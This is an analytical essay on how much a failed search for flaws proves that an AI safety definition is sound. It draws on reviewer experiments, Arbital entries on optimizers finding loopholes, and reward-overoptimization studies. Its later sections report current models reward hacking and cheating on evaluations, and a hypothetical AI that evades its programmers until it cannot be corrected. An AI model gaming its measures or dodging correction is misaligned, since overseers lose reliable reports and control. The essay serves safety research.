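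The number of cases grows very fast with the number of conditions. If an event depends on five conditions, each of which either holds or doesn't, the conditions can combine in 32 ways. A rule for when the event happens has to answer yes or no for each combination, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, more than four billion. Glymour and co-authors doubt that testing definitions against stories would let anyone know they had found a correct definition of causation, though they don't infer that none exists. The same difficulty applies to a safety definition that has survived every story so far.

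### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed, and one of their tools, the Good-Turing estimate, seems to offer a solution. I. J. Good developed it from an idea of Alan Turing's. A tester might run a robot 1,000 times at random, sort the runs by what the robot did, and find that some kinds of behaviour turn up hundreds of times and 12 kinds turn up exactly once. Each of those 12 runs would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999, and no other run would have been. So about 1.2% of future runs should show a kind of behaviour that the tester hasn't yet seen.

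A related point applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which researchers compare tools. The software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme explains in *Adversarial Benchmarking* that if a benchmark is a random sample of real problems, the problems in it almost entirely determine what share of real problems are of a kind it leaves out. The argument about the removed run shows how a sample can reveal how much is missing from it.

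The 1.2% describes future runs by the same random process. A dangerous behaviour might require 30 particular moves in a row, which wedge a door open and save the robot some time. If the robot chooses at random from four moves at each step, it will do this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. The tester would never see the behaviour, and the 1.2% is still correct for random runs because the behaviour adds practically nothing to it. But a planner that looks for the fastest way to finish may wedge the door every time.

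Human reviewers don't sample counterexamples at random. Suppose five reviewers each report the same three counterexamples. None has turned up only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next one will be new is zero. That would be reassuring if the reviewers had sampled at random, but we would expect the same reports if all five had read the same papers.

Reviewers sometimes report how much ground they covered instead, which can also be misleading. Software testers use fuzzers, tools that run a program on many automatically generated inputs, and often judge them by how much of the program's code the inputs reach. Böhme and collaborators at Google found that the fuzzer that reaches the most code may be the worst at finding bugs. Rankings also depend on the programs in the test set. Böhme reports that a fuzzer called LibFuzzer would have beaten all the others on one popular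 benchmark if the programs had been smaller.

Böhme still thinks researchers should look for counterexamples and tentatively accept a claim only after failing to find any. He criticizes people who collect successes instead, which he considers a much worse way to learn where a tool falls short. This is a fair defence of failed searches, but only compared with collecting successes.

### Where the highest score lies

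Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment written largely by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has several entries about the gap between the options people consider and the options an optimizer searches. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets it out with two sets of policies. A programmer gives an AI an objective $U$, hoping to promote what people really want, $V$. The programmer considers the policies in a set $\Pi_N$, and the AI searches a set $\Pi_M$, which includes some that never occurred to the programmer. Things go wrong when

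$$\pi_1 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi], \qquad \pi_0 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi], \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the best policy the programmer thought of and $\pi_0$ is the best one the AI can find. The programmer checks that $\pi_1$ is good and approves the objective, but the AI carries out $\pi_0$, which may be terrible. With a safety definition in place, the policies open to the programmer and to the AI all satisfy the letter of the definition, but reviewers who find no counterexample have searched only $\Pi_N$, the policies people thought of.

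Arbital's main example is a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize how much better it gets at compressing what it observes. Schmidhuber expected this to motivate science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts long strings of ones or zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the device revealed the key, and then the AI could compress it to almost nothing.

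This story also supports human review, because a person in the audience found the flaw within minutes. Yudkowsky had asked what would score highest, while Schmidhuber had asked what good things would score well. Reviewers who ask Yudkowsky's question are presumably more likely to find a flaw, but they still have to think of the answer.

An optimizer's highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of what is possible, where it looks to people like a very odd case of what they asked for, or like something else altogether. Arbital calls this *edge instantiation*, and its entry cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an optimizer maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. The 10 cm rule shows how this happens. Suppose a robot has to finish as fast as possible, and its objective doesn't include how much room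 it leaves around the vase. Every centimetre of room makes the route slightly longer, so the fastest route leaves none. A designer who had watched people walk round vases would never have seen that case, because people leave room without thinking about it.

Giving the AI a target to meet, rather than a quantity to maximize, doesn't remove the problem. The same entry imagines an AI asked to fill a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. If it scores 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. Behaviour also either meets or fails a safety definition, so an AI that maximizes its chance of meeting one may take similar precautions.

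People may be especially bad at thinking of such solutions. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people looking for ways to reach a goal search among those they would also like for other reasons. For example, someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. As an objection to this theory, the entry points out that chess players can find moves they hope their opponents won't play. Perhaps they do this by deliberately taking the opponent's side, a step people forget when they like a proposal. The entry also suggests that people make a simpler mistake. They notice that a good policy would raise the score and don't ask whether another policy would raise it more.

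Arbital presents all this as speculation about psychology and offers no experiments. If the speculation is right, reviewers share a blind spot that doesn't come from reading the same papers, so recruiting people from other fields wouldn't remove it.

Designers who notice a strange solution usually forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* warns that if a designer adds a penalty to rule out an AI's best option, $X$, the next-best option may be something very similar that just escapes the penalty. Whatever made $X$ score well probably makes similar options score well too. According to *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the replacement may be "just as dangerous".

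The entry's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tidies files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers forbid that. It then tries cocaine, a new drug that isn't on the list of forbidden drugs, building a machine that administers heroin, paying people to do it, and finally an advertising campaign. The programmers block each of these, and the AI goes back to helping people take out the rubbish. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to correct, it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

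A reviewer who watched the AI take out the rubbish would have found nothing wrong. The AI behaved well because the remaining bad options were still beyond its reach. A failed search for loopholes at that stage would be weak evidence about the next stage, even if the reviewers had been thorough and the AI had been searching the whole time too.

Arbital lists conditions for this pattern. The AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, the world must be too complicated for anyone to list every option similar to the forbidden one, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. If someone forbids a noughts-and-crosses program from playing in the centre, they can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. A chess program has far too many positions to check, but its designers can define winning exactly, so they don't need an endless series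 of patches.

In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano accepts most of this but doubts that it will matter much in practice. He thinks few sensible people would build a system that maximizes one thing and uses improvised penalties to exclude bad results, because that approach looks doomed. According to the reply to his comment, the disagreement is about whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a large space of options. Christiano has in mind designs that wouldn't, such as agents that act on human approval. The person replying predicts that these designs would turn out to maximize something somewhere once someone worked out the details. If Christiano is right, a loose definition will face less optimization pressure than the calculations above suggest. But a safety definition that has been repaired several times looks a lot like an objective with a list of exceptions.

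### Arguments that cover a whole class

Reviewers can reason about whole classes of behaviours instead of checking them one at a time, so the number of behaviours alone doesn't make review hopeless. A single argument can cover infinitely many cases, as does the proof that the sum of any two even numbers is even.

Suppose the vase in the world with 100 states stands in an alcove behind a wall. A reviewer checks each of the four actions in each state and finds that none brings the robot into contact with the vase. After these 400 checks, the reviewer knows that none of the $10^{60}$ simple policies can knock it over. Policies that use memory or chance can't either, because they choose from the same actions. Even an optimizer with unlimited search power would find no counterexample. The reviewer has ruled out every bad policy without listing them all, just as the planning method found the best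 policy in that world without listing the others.

There are similar ways out of Anderson's contest between Paddy and Brian. If half of the security bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, a new compiler might remove them all at once. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to find every bug in it. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and the platform harder to sell.

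Reasoning about classes of behaviour strengthens the evidence only if the classes cover everything the definition allows. Suppose reviewers of the 10 cm rule divide behaviours into those that leave the vase alone, those that move it and those that break it. These classes seem to cover every possible behaviour. The reviewers decide that moving the vase a few centimetres is harmless, so they never consider a vase that ends up half over the edge of its shelf. There are infinitely many ways to move the vase, and the reviewers judged them all by a few typical ones, so they were still sampling even though they reasoned about classes.

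A search that ends with a stated reason why no counterexample can exist is therefore much stronger evidence than one that ends because nobody could think of another scenario, since other people can check the reason line by line. The detection probability then becomes the chance that the argument would have failed somewhere if the definition were unsound. This can be far higher than the chance of guessing the right behaviour, but it can also be lower than it seems. Mathematicians spent decades on the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials, before a counterexample turned up, though nobody had a complete proof that it was true.

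Littlewood and Strigini would settle how far to trust such arguments by looking at their record. If someone claims that a design is simple enough to be free of faults on logical grounds alone, they want statistics on many small, similar designs for which people made the same claim. They give a formula for the related question of how far to trust a development method. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees it succeed $n$ times out of $n$ should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

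$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes, the formula gives about a 92% chance that the next case will also succeed. If the cases were arguments for safety definitions, the next argument would still have a one in twelve chance of being wrong, even if it covered infinitely many behaviours. The formula assumes that the cases are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini think it is probably too optimistic for software projects, which differ a good deal from each other.

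A computer-checked proof removes most of the doubt about the reasoning. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. The reviewer with 400 checks assumed that the wall was there and that only direct contact could topple the vase. If the robot is heavy enough to shake the floor, the vase may fall even though every check is correct.

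Also, the reviewer proved only that the robot never touches the vase, but the designer wanted the broader "no side effects", and no one has a complete list of those. An argument about a whole class is most useful when people can state the harm exactly, such as contact with an object or a message leaving a computer. Reviewers can't argue this way about harms nobody has described, because they have no class to reason about.

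Designers can get some of this benefit by shrinking the search space instead. Arbital favours having an AI work within a set of approved strategies rather than allowing every conceivable strategy except those on a list of bans. If a robot must cross a room by one of twelve approved routes, reviewers can examine every route, and the optimizer can't choose one they haven't seen. This definition is stricter, though, because the robot will be stuck whenever furniture blocks all twelve.

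## Experiments on how often reviewers find known flaws

To measure a search's detection probability, $d$, researchers have to give reviewers work with known flaws and count how many they find, because $d$ can't be inferred from a failed search alone. They have mostly done this with software and scientific papers, and only recently with definitions.

### The Pvote review

In 2007 a group of security experts reviewed Pvote, a 460-line program for voting machines that Ka-Ping Yee wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The reviewers spent a total of about 90 hours on it, or nearly 12 minutes a line, and found no bugs. Yee and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, realised that they could not tell from this result how good the reviewers were at finding bugs.

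Yee and Wagner planted three bugs in a 100-line region of the code, one easy, one medium and one hard, and had reviewers search it. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces a message in which Wagner describes the conditions, which favoured the reviewers. The reviewers knew which 100 lines to search and that they contained at least one bug. They had a description of the program's design and a detailed written argument for why the original was secure. They could also question Yee and Wagner, who warned that they were playing untrustworthy insiders and might lie. To save time, though, the two promised to answer truthfully about anything the reviewers could check themselves, such as how Python works or what the program does when run.

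Reviewers spent about 20 reviewer-hours without finding the hard bug. They spent 12 minutes a line, almost exactly as much as in the original review, and this time they knew there was something to find. If the original program had contained an equally well-hidden bug, the first 90 hours of review could easily have missed it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a program that has run without failing also applies to a bug that nobody has found. By that formula, someone who starts with practically no opinion about how hard the bug is to find should give it an even chance of going unfound for another 20 hours.

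Ordinary testing might not have caught such a bug either. Before an election, officials often cast a few trial ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the count. Wagner says he and Yee deliberately chose a bug that would pass this test.

The review still gave Yee some confidence that Pvote had no accidental bugs. This is reasonable, because programmers don't try to hide their mistakes, while Yee and Wagner were imitating someone who does. People who write safety definitions don't try to hide flaws either, so their reviewers may do better than the Pvote reviewers did against the hard bug. But the writers have already removed every flaw they noticed. At least one careful person has therefore overlooked each remaining flaw, and reviewers with similar training may overlook it for the same reason.

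### What developers overlook

Edmundson and co-authors (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, all of common types, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done well partly by objecting to more of the code. This matters when interpreting a failed search, because a reviewer who objects to everything will reject sound work as well as unsound work.

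Reviewers are much better at spotting flaws of a kind they have seen before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants, most of them professional developers, one of two versions of a program of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. One version pasted whatever the user typed into a database query, so an attacker could type in part of a command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard example in security textbooks. The other version let employees buy a negative number of days off, in which case the company would pay them. Both flaws come from failing to check user input, and the same sort of check would fix either. SQL injection was found by 52 of the 80 participants given that version (65%), while only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the flaw in theirs.

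This difference makes clean reviews from a panel much weaker evidence than the average detection rate suggests. Suppose an unsound program is equally likely to have either flaw. The average detection rate is then 43%, and if it applied to both flaws, ten reviewers would all miss the flaw about 0.4% of the time. But ten reviewers drawn from this group would almost never all miss the SQL injection, and they would all miss the negative number about 9% of the time. Averaged over the two flaws, they would all miss 4.6% of the time, which is 13 times as often. The Bayes factor from ten clean reviews falls from about 280 to about 22.

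Each flaw was found by some participants. With only two flaws in the experiment, we can't tell how many others every participant would have missed.

The participants hadn't known that the study was about security. After the first review, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited them to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. Some of the others had noticed an ordinary bug, planted by the researchers as an attention check, and mistook it for the vulnerability. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability in the code they reviewed, even after learning that it existed.

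*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up experiment on how much instructions given before a review affect what developers find. The researchers planted two flaws in a program that registers users for a website. The program copied users' personal details into a log file when the database reported an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. Of 33 developers with no special instructions, one noticed the log and seven noticed MD5. The one who noticed the log worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about that kind of mistake. Another 41 developers reviewed the program after reading that the researchers cared about security, and they found the flaws far more often.

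The table gives rough values of $d$ estimated from both experiments. The last column gives the Bayes factor, $1/(1-d)$, from one reviewer finding nothing, assuming the flaw in that row is the only one the program could have had.

| Flaw | What reviewers knew | Found by | $d$ | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Nothing about security | 52 of 80 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| SQL injection | After a second look, with a warning | 65 of 80 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
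| Negative number of days | Nothing about security | 14 of 66 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Negative number of days | After a second look, with a warning | 21 of 66 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| Personal details in a log | Nothing about security | 1 of 33 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| Personal details in a log | To look for security flaws | 19 of 41 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| MD5 | Nothing about security | 7 of 33 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| MD5 | To look for security flaws | 25 of 41 | 0.61 | 2.6 |

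People who review a safety definition usually know that they should look for danger, so the rows with instructions or a warning are the better guide. The Bayes factors in those rows run from 1.5 to 5.3. If 10% of definitions are sound, one clean review at these rates would raise that to between 14% and 37%. People who read a definition for another reason, such as to build on it in their own work, are closer to the developers who knew nothing about security. If they report no flaws, that is very weak evidence that the definition is sound, even if there are a lot of them.

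Some developers in the follow-up also worked through more detailed guidance, either a checklist of 22 questions or a shorter one with only the seven that applied to the code. Both lists contained questions that pointed to the planted flaws, but neither improved detection significantly. Perhaps most of the developers who missed MD5 didn't know it was broken, in which case a question about outdated methods wouldn't have helped them much.

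These rates could underestimate how often serious reviewers find flaws. The participants were volunteers working on unfamiliar code for a five-dollar donation to charity, and Braz and colleagues accept that people may take more care over their own projects. Two security engineers who tried the follow-up task beforehand each found both flaws. But the rates could also be too high, because the programs were short and the researchers chose common, well-known flaws for the follow-up. A reviewer of a safety definition has no list of common flaws to remember, and can't run the definition to see what it does.

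### Errors planted in papers

Peer reviewing a scientific paper is closer to reviewing a definition, because reviewers mostly have to find errors by reading and thinking. They also miss many. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to established reviewers, none of whom found more than five.

Training seems to make little difference to how well reviewers detect errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to one of two kinds of training or to none. Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, combined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

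A paper with eight errors is much easier to refute than a paper with one. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of the eight is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. Similarly, almost any competent review will show that a safety definition with many separate flaws is unsound. As the author repairs the flaws, the chance that a review finds any falls towards the chance of finding the last one, which will usually be below 30% because reviewers tend to find the easy flaws first.

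A reviewer's success in early rounds is weak evidence that they will find the flaws in later ones. Someone who broke the first five versions of a definition could miss a flaw in the sixth, because the first five may each have had several flaws, while the sixth has only one that is harder to see.

### AI reviewers

AI systems can review a definition thousands of times for less than it costs to hire one expert. These reviews raise $d$ only if they find real counterexamples, and they help most when people would have missed those counterexamples.

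*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested whether AI models could find counterexamples to 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. A model was given the problem and the incorrect program, and had to supply a valid input for which the program gave the wrong output. Refuting a safety definition has the same logical form, with behaviours that the definition allows in place of valid inputs.

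The best models found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the flawed programs, even though their contest ratings suggested they could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. Those models date from early 2025 and current ones are far stronger, so the 9% figure is out of date. The gap between solving and refuting matters more, because it suggests that an AI's skill at writing good definitions may not reliably predict its skill at finding counterexamples to bad ones.

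The researchers also told the models to search with partly random inputs, as human contestants often do. Most models did worse overall, but they found counterexamples to 6% of the programs they had failed to break in their other attempts. A weaker method can therefore be worth adding if it fails on different cases. However, the benchmark can't show whether AI models find flaws that people miss, because it includes only programs for which human experts had already found a counterexample.

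A computer can check a counterexample to a contest program by running a correct program on the same input. No such check exists for most definitions, so someone has to judge whether a proposed counterexample is real. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied this harder case in *The Counterexample Game*, using a procedure much like the builder-breaker game. They wrote simple definitions of 20 everyday concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of an AI model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

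Some of the model's counterexamples were good. It described a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing as a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". All five human judges (the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted this. Other counterexamples failed, such as a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, which the model offered against a definition of neighbours as people who live close to each other. The judges replied that two miles can be close in the countryside.

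The human judges accepted an average of 32% of a sample of 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since surpassed. The same model, acting as the judge, accepted 60%. It accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that a human judge had accepted, but also about 47% of those that a human judge had rejected.

These percentages show how often a proposed counterexample is real, not how often a search finds one, so they aren't values of $d$. A model that proposes a hundred bad counterexamples and one good one has still refuted the definition, provided somebody recognises the good one. But a judge that accepts 47% of bad counterexamples would be useless for this. Suppose a model makes five attempts to refute a sound definition, so all five are bad. If the judge's errors are independent, it rejects all five only about 4% of the time. A refutation accepted by that judge would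 therefore be almost no evidence against a definition. People would have to check the counterexamples themselves, and the cost of their time would again limit the search.

Human judgement isn't a firm standard here either, because the judges often disagreed, for example over whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child. After correcting for chance, the model agreed with the majority of the judges slightly more than any two judges agreed with each other. Safety researchers can avoid some of this disagreement by requiring, as Christiano and colleagues do, that the bad outcome be unambiguous.

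The later rounds bear most directly on what a failed search is worth. Drucker and Mahowald ran some games for 50 rounds, with models from three companies taking turns at random. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, and the share of counterexamples that the AI judge accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Someone watching only the attacks would have thought that the definitions were getting much better. But the same judge also rated how accurately each definition captured its concept, and those ratings stopped rising after the second round. The models were apparently running out of good counterexamples before the definitions ran out of flaws. (A rating from 1 to 5 could hide small improvements, and the judge was the same AI model throughout.)

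Suppose the researchers had stopped a game once ten attacks in a row had failed. With 9% of attacks still succeeding, ten attacks would all fail about 39% of the time, if the attacks were independent. In those cases, the attackers would have declared the definition safe against their attacks when they could still break it.

Giving the models a record of the earlier counterexamples and repairs didn't help them find better ones. Some repairs also undid earlier ones. When defining an expert, for example, the models added and removed the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, about four times in each game. A human builder would probably notice the repetition, but people also lose things a definition got right when they repair it, as with the robot that could no longer see any reason to close the door.

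So AI reviewers can raise $d$, but there is less evidence that they do so by finding counterexamples people would miss. These experiments measured whether models find counterexamples that people would accept, and nobody recorded which ones people would have failed to think of. Models learn largely from what people have written, which is a reason to expect them to miss some of the same counterexamples. But they don't miss all of the same ones, since AI systems have refuted mathematical conjectures that people had failed to refute for decades. In mathematics, though, a computer can often confirm a counterexample, so a model can try millions of candidates without a person having to judge each one.

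### Planting flaws in a safety definition

Anyone who commissions a review of a safety definition could test the reviewers as Yee and Wagner did. Before the review, the definition's author writes several altered versions, each weakened to allow a particular dangerous behaviour, and gives them to the reviewers along with the real one. For example, the repaired 10 cm rule says that the robot may not leave anything unstable. An altered version might say only that every object must rest on something, which lets the robot leave a vase half over the edge of its shelf. If the reviewers find nothing wrong with the real definition, that is evidence that it is sound only if they also catch most of the altered ones.

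Each reviewer should see only one version of any definition, because a reviewer who sees both the original and an altered copy can find the flaw by comparing them. For this reason, Wagner had to withhold from the public the part of Pvote's documentation that contained the original code. Reviewers also shouldn't know how many definitions contain planted flaws, because people search differently once they know there is something to find. The flaws should vary in difficulty, as they did in Pvote, because planting only obvious ones will make $d$ too high.

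Useful calibration takes many planted flaws, because the statistics are the same as for clean test runs. If reviewers catch all of ten planted flaws, the 95% upper limit on the share they miss is still 26%, which guarantees a Bayes factor of only about 3.9. Raising confidence from 10% to 50% takes a factor of 9, and to guarantee that, reviewers would have to catch all of 26 planted flaws. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes a factor of 81, which would require catching all of about 240. Few research groups could write that many different flaws, and persuading human reviewers to look for them all would be even harder. AI reviewers could be asked to look for all of them, which may be the best reason to calibrate AI reviewers first.

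These figures apply only to flaws like the planted ones. To plant a flaw, someone has to think of it, so nobody can plant one from a blind spot they share with the reviewers. In the blind-spot formula, results on planted flaws can be used to estimate $c$, the chance that a reviewer finds a flaw outside the blind spot, but not $b$, the share of flaws inside it. If 40% of real flaws are of a kind that neither the panel nor the planter can imagine, the panel could catch all 240 planted flaws, and its failure to find a flaw in a definition would still multiply the odds that the definition is sound by only 2.5.

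The author can do somewhat better by planting flaws that earlier reviewers missed and that were discovered some other way. But a flaw becomes well known once it is discovered, so new reviewers may recognise it from their reading, as most developers recognise SQL injection. Asking outsiders to plant the flaws also helps, to the extent that they think differently from the reviewers. An optimizer can supply flaws that no person thought of, but only ones it has already found.

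## Experiments that set stronger optimizers against a fixed objective

To test the effects of stronger optimization, researchers train increasingly capable agents on a fixed objective and check whether the agents still do what people wanted. The agents maximize a proxy reward, and the researchers use a separate true reward, which the agents don't optimize, to represent what they want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one.

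### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in a video game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers then varied optimization power (the range of policies an agent can effectively search), mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

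In one task, the agent drives cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp weren't moving.

For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the drop came suddenly at a threshold in network size. Someone who tested only networks below the threshold would have had little warning, even by extrapolating from the results.

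Checking whether the two rewards usually agree wouldn't have been enough either. In most of the tasks Pan and colleagues examined, runs with a high proxy reward also tended to have a high true reward, yet reward hacking still happened. A correlation describes the runs of one policy, and the optimizer may move to a different policy. In the highway task, the correlation was negative, so this check could have exposed the problem there. Pan and colleagues also tried three automatic detectors that compared each agent with a small, trusted one. Each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

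All nine proxies were flawed and the strongest agents exposed five, so the detection probability $d$ was about 0.56, and a clean result would have had a Bayes factor of 2.25. With only the smallest agents, the factor would have been closer to 1. These estimates are very rough because there were only nine cases, and the flaws in the other four proxies may be harmless.

### Choosing the best of *n* answers

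Language models show a smoother decline. Developers often train them against a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how hard one can optimize against such a model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller proxy models. The researchers then optimized against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

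Their simplest optimizer was best-of-$n$, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Raising $n$ increases only the search power.

They measured how far this selection moves behaviour away from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-$n$ it has an exact value. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

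$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ samples. The divergence is 0.64 for $n = 4$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$, so each further step away from the original model takes many more samples than the one before.

Writing $d_{\text{KL}}$ for the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows the curve

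$$R = d_{\text{KL}}\,(\alpha - \beta\, d_{\text{KL}})$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score starts at zero, rises to a peak at $d_{\text{KL}} = \alpha/2\beta$, and is back at zero by $\alpha/\beta$. The proxy score goes on rising throughout. Suppose the gold score peaks when $n$ is 32, where the KL divergence is 2.5. The whole gain will be gone at four times that divergence, which is an $n$ of about 60,000. Someone who tested the proxy with up to 32 answers would have seen it improve the results every time.

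Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Overoptimization can therefore be predictable, at least to someone who can see the gold score. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score well, produced a similar rise and fall that fit a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

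Larger proxies did better because their $\beta$ was smaller, which moves the peak further out. But the curve eventually turns down for any $\beta$ above zero. Good results up to some level of search show that $\beta$ is small but can't show that it is zero.

A larger language model didn't make the problem worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, but the result is a reason not to use a model's size as a measure of its search power, which in this experiment came from the number of answers or the amount of training.

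### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace this wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and the idea to earlier work by Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* kind, the proxy is the true value plus random noise. Whoever picks the highest proxy score is partly picking lucky noise, so the winner disappoints. If the true value $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and follow bell curves, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

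$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true value and the noise have equal variance, half the gain in the proxy is real. The true value still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the *extremal* kind, in which the optimizer reaches answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may reward length without limit, and the optimizer will produce answers too long to be useful. The proxy is right about ordinary answers, so checking it on those wouldn't reveal the problem.

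In the *causal* kind, the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In the *adversarial* kind, the agent manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

### How often current models cheat

Models now manipulate the measures used to judge them. They score well by exploiting flaws in the measurement instead of doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes OpenAI's o3 doing this. On one set of tasks, the evaluators first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Where they found cheating, they then read every run of that kind of task and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

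By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make some measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. For this model, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

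Cheating rates vary widely between tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from 0% for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The security company Gray Swan's newer *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such figures because they depend on what opportunities to cheat a test offers and what its designers count as cheating.

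### Whether capability makes it worse

Evidence that stronger optimization increases cheating comes mainly from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models in which developers had used this training to make the second model from the first. Across eight test settings, the second model in each pair exploited its instructions 32% to 170% more often. The increase was largest on coding tasks, which make up much of this training. Letting a model reason for longer also raised the rate slightly overall, though for every model it lowered the rate in at least one setting.

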